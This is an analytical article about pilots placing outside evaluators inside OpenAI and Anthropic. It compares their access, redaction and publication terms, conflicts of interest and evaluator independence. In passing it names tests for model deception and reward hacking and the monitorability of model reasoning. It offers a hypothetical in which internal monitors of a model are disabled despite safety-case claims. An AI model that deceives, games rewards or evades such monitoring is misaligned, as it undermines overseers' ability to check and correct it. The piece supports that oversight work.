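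Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a shorter and narrower assignment. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, starting in early December. Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read those models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents.

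Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will use their own software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the "primary audience" for the findings is its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

### How the terms compare

OpenAI's new terms are a clear improvement on the contracts it described in November 2025, which required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, and OpenAI has agreed not to request redactions from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable.

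| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people, for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, checkpoints, data, records and researchers | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
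| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within predefined categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic says it has no veto | What employees say needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | No published results about internal-only models |
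| What the evaluator can say about the limits | In METR's November study, whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions or a refusal to attest affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how its restrictions affected the conclusions |

The rights in the last row matter because an evaluator that can describe its own limits can at least warn readers not to assume that silence means it found no problems. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of its pilot. Transluce will document the conditions it worked under using a published standard, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should help readers compare its pilot with others.

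Transluce's terms bar it from publicly discussing internal-only models, which is odd because embedding an evaluator is most useful for models that outsiders can't otherwise test. If Transluce found that one of OpenAI's tests missed serious deception in an unreleased model, it would have to show the same weakness in a released model before publishing the result.

However, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This could be very useful to the committee, whose members otherwise rely heavily on what executives tell them. The committee can also delay a release, so a private report to it could have more effect than a redacted public one.

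The committee also has a role in disputes. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to executives and the committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly if that isn't enough. Evaluators can therefore raise disputes with people other than the managers whose work they are examining. But OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access.

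None of the evaluators has the unrestricted access to the company that Altman's promise seemed to imply. NPR reports that Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

An approved list of contacts directs evaluators to people who know the subject and protects those people from accusations of talking without permission. But the company's choice of contacts can affect what evaluators learn. For example, the staff who designed a test will understand it best but may be the least likely to see its flaws.

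OpenAI's protocols also address conflicts of interest, through disclosures and cooling-off periods. Waiting periods matter because the field is small and people can move between evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo and later worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI. There was nothing improper about that move, but an evaluator who hopes to make a similar one soon has a reason to soften criticism of the developer. The rule's usefulness depends on how long people have to wait and whether it covers moves in both directions.

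For Transluce's pilot, OpenAI can screen the embedded staff for conflicts and security or confidentiality problems. Skipping such checks on people who will handle unreleased models would be reckless. But a company could also use the approval process to exclude a harsh critic, so it would help if evaluators disclosed how many of their proposed staff the company had rejected.

### When an employee tells an evaluator about a problem

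Suppose Heron's developer has adopted Apollo's terms. The developer states in its safety case that automated monitors have covered all internal use of Heron. An engineer tells an embedded evaluator that staff switched off the monitors for nine days because they were slowing everyone down.

If the engineer is not on the approved list, the evaluator has to involve the company before discussing the details with the engineer. An engineer who wanted to stay anonymous might end the conversation there. If the engineer is on the list, the two can talk freely, but the evaluator can publish information from the conversation only if the company formally attests to it or the evaluator can establish it independently.

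If the company declines the evaluator's request for an attestation, the evaluator would next look for other evidence. Apollo's first-stage access includes monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, so the evaluator might find a nine-day gap in the records. That would establish the finding without relying on the engineer. The company could ask for the log to be removed from the report as confidential, but it couldn't object to the finding just because it looks bad. The evaluator could also explain how removing the log affected readers' ability to check the conclusion.

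This is harder if the agreed access doesn't cover the relevant records. The evaluator can then disclose that the company declined to attest to something and explain how this limits the report's conclusions. For example, it might write that it could not confirm the safety case's claim about monitoring. A careful reader would notice that something was wrong but might never learn about the nine days.

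An evaluator shouldn't publish a serious accusation on one person's word without some confirmation. The engineer could be mistaken, or might have seen the monitors go down on one system while another took over. But the company may decline to attest because the claim is false, because nobody has checked it, or because it is true and embarrassing. Readers can't tell which reason applies, and the company has little incentive to explain.

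A better clause would require the company to give its reasons to someone other than the managers involved. Transluce's terms already give it a route to the Safety and Security Committee. If Apollo can use the same route, it could tell the directors exactly what the engineer had said, and they could demand the records before deciding whether to allow a launch.

Under Anthropic's terms as EconoTimes describes them, the evaluator could report that an engineer had described a nine-day gap without needing the company's attestation, though it would presumably try to confirm this first. Anthropic couldn't veto the finding, so the public would still learn of the gap. The company could remove details it judged to fall within a sensitive category, such as which monitors had failed and how someone might exploit the failure.

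The result would be different if Anthropic kept the wider right to redact that it had over METR's November study. A gap in monitoring is non-public information, so the company could redact all mention of it. METR could then disclose only that something had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers of an Anthropic report might then know about as little as readers of an OpenAI report after a refusal to attest.

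### The dismissal of three safety researchers

These terms are useful only if employees are willing to talk. In October 2026, after Altman's promise but before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI denied dismissing them over their safety concerns.

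In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues say they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was working out its policies as it went. Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood, and thought close communication was essential to building trust.

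Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable so humans could monitor it. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang says an executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked for it to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. She says she later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

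The three also deny leaking information to the press about less monitorable model designs. They say the resulting article damaged their own work.

The three researchers' account is far more detailed than OpenAI's, but they have an interest in presenting their conduct as normal. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential information or risking a lawsuit. The researchers may also have sincerely followed one understanding of the rules while the company applied a stricter one. An outsider would need to see the policies in force at the time and what the three shared to judge whether dismissal was fair.

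Whoever is right, the dismissals affect other employees. They have seen colleagues lose their jobs after contact with an outside safety organisation, and many can't know exactly what was allowed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with such organisations. They also worried that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or sharply reduce outside auditors' access.

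OpenAI kept working with METR and brought in three other organisations. The approved list also gives some employees the clarity the letter requested. But it does little for an engineer who isn't on the list and has noticed something alarming. The engineer would have to trust that a conversation the company knows about won't cause trouble later. No public evidence shows that OpenAI designed the list in response to the dismissals, though together they will probably make unplanned conversations rarer.

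These conversations matter because an evaluator can only request records it knows about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. In the Heron example, the evaluator might never have looked for a gap in the monitoring if the engineer had said nothing.

### Whether the pilot meets Altman's promise

Von Arx thinks OpenAI's programme is much narrower than what Altman promised. She said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work.

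Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion but is more pleased with the pilot. He considers all four organisations good choices and credits OpenAI for starting the work voluntarily. He objects that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise, which made him suspect that the company was backing away from that promise.

Transluce's description of its access supports the critics on the central point. Transluce says the access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", and it had no reason to understate what it had negotiated.

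OpenAI told NPR that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed to its process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Ahmad wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small. A team with a defined question can begin at once, while six people with access to everything could spend their first month locating OpenAI's records. "Employee-like" is also vague, since employees at a secretive company don't all see the same things, and a new salesperson may know less about a training run than Apollo's team will.

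But Altman himself chose the phrase, after Amodei had made a similar promise. Anthropic also had no agreed standards to follow, yet it gave METR access close to that of its own risk teams. OpenAI could have said plainly in November that the pilot was a first step towards a promise it had not yet kept.

There is some evidence that the pilot is a first step. Transluce says the two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 with "broader and deeper embedded access", though they haven't settled the details. The pilot will look like reasonable caution if the next agreement includes access to Slack and free contact with staff, but Mowshowitz's suspicion will be much harder to dismiss if OpenAI renews the current limits.

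### Accenture, Goodfire and the meaning of independent

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture doesn't fit this description very well. Anthropic pays for its work, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers.

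Accenture is so big that it probably doesn't need Anthropic's fees, which is an advantage over a small laboratory with one major client. Their business relationship is more of a concern, because Accenture helps companies deploy AI. A finding that Claude was unsafe could embarrass Accenture in front of clients who had adopted Claude on its advice. Its own programmers would also have to reconsider a tool they use heavily.

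Being a customer also gives Accenture some reason to be strict, because it would rather find a dangerous flaw itself than have a client find it. Faculty's specialists might also care less about the wider firm's sales than its senior partners do. Still, Homewood and colleagues recommended avoiding compliance reviewers that sell other services to the company under review, and a reviewer that is a large customer of that company presents much the same problem.

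Anthropic acknowledges part of this. To its credit, it said in the same announcement that funding should come from a common pool or from government, but that neither source exists yet. This admission doesn't make Accenture more independent, though, and Accenture would still be a major customer even with a pooled fund.

Accenture can reasonably count as an external tester, and its knowledge of how businesses use AI could help it find problems that a research group would miss. Anthropic should not rely on it alone to judge whether a model is safe. Accenture's findings would be more convincing if METR, which takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, could examine the same evidence and publish any disagreement.

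Goodfire raises a different problem, because its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire's staff work for an outside organisation, so they fit the usual definition of embedded evaluators. But in the three lines model they would be closest to the first line, because they help the people who build the product make it safer.

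Helping developers improve models during training may be the most productive use of outside evaluators. If Goodfire finds a dangerous tendency during training and OpenAI's researchers fix it that week, the public benefits even without a report. But an evaluator that has helped improve a model is poorly placed to judge whether the model is good enough, because it would partly be assessing its own work.

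Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, apparently because it thought it could do more good outside. Refusing that much money is decent evidence that Goodfire isn't simply trying to please OpenAI. Both companies would be wise to rule out a sale for some time after the assessment, because the prospect of a later offer could still influence Goodfire.

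Evaluators need the right skills as well as access and independence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are assessing. According to EconoTimes, she also warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. Readers may struggle to tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic is safer, even if every evaluator reports honestly, because four organisations are answering different questions at OpenAI and others are working at Anthropic.

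Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison helps explain the evaluators' access but overstates their power. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank can't remove them because it dislikes their findings, whereas METR and Apollo work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement with the companies.

Governments could change this. Amodei includes embedded evaluators among the five principles he proposes for frontier AI legislation, and Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Lawmakers should treat such a proposal as useful advice from an interested party, since Anthropic would be helping to write the rules for its own evaluators.
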